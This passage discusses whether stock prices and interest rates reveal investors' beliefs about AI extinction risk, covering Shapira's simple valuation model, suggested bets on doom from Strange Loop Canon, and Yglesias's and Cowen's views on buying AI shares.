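Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, says in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that a valuation based on a pessimist's assumptions gives the S&P 500's actual price of about 20 times next year's expected profits. In a simple model, the price divided by next year's profits is about 1 / (required return + yearly risk of extinction − growth of profits). With a required return of 7%, the result is 20 for growth of 2% and no risk, for growth of 4% and a risk of 2%, and for growth of 6% and a risk of 4%, so someone who holds any of these views can think that shares are fairly priced. Shapira seems to find interest rates harder to explain,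 since he titled that part of the discussion "Where Cowen Has Me".

The blog Strange Loop Canon first sided with Cowen but then conceded part of the opposing case. It suggests betting on volatility or higher interest rates, repeatedly renewing put options, or, for anyone with a few million dollars, buying a custom contract from a bank. But it warns that an investor can run out of money while waiting for others to agree, and accepts that someone who expects doom to arrive without warning has no bet available. A custom contract also pays out only if the bank survives the collapse it insures against.

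### Buying AI shares instead

People who fear AI tend to bet on its success. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) reports that they have given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend call options on share indexes, which gain if the market rises sharply. He explains that they expect AI to become enormously powerful before it poses a risk of extinction. The expectation of powerful AI matters most to an ordinary investor, and optimists share it. He admits it is a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view is so hard to tell apart from optimism.

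Shares have practical advantages over a short position in bonds. Their owner pays no interest while she waits, and she can expect a normal return even if AI disappoints, provided she did not overpay. Cowen objects that this makes shares an easy bet, so owning them is weak evidence of what someone really believes. Shares are also risky. In August 2026, Cowen wrote that Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had lost $35 billion within two weeks in July.

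Owning AI shares instead of an index fund also doesn't show a person's credence in extinction, because that credence cancels out when the two investments are compared, as the no side's credence does in a prepaid bet.
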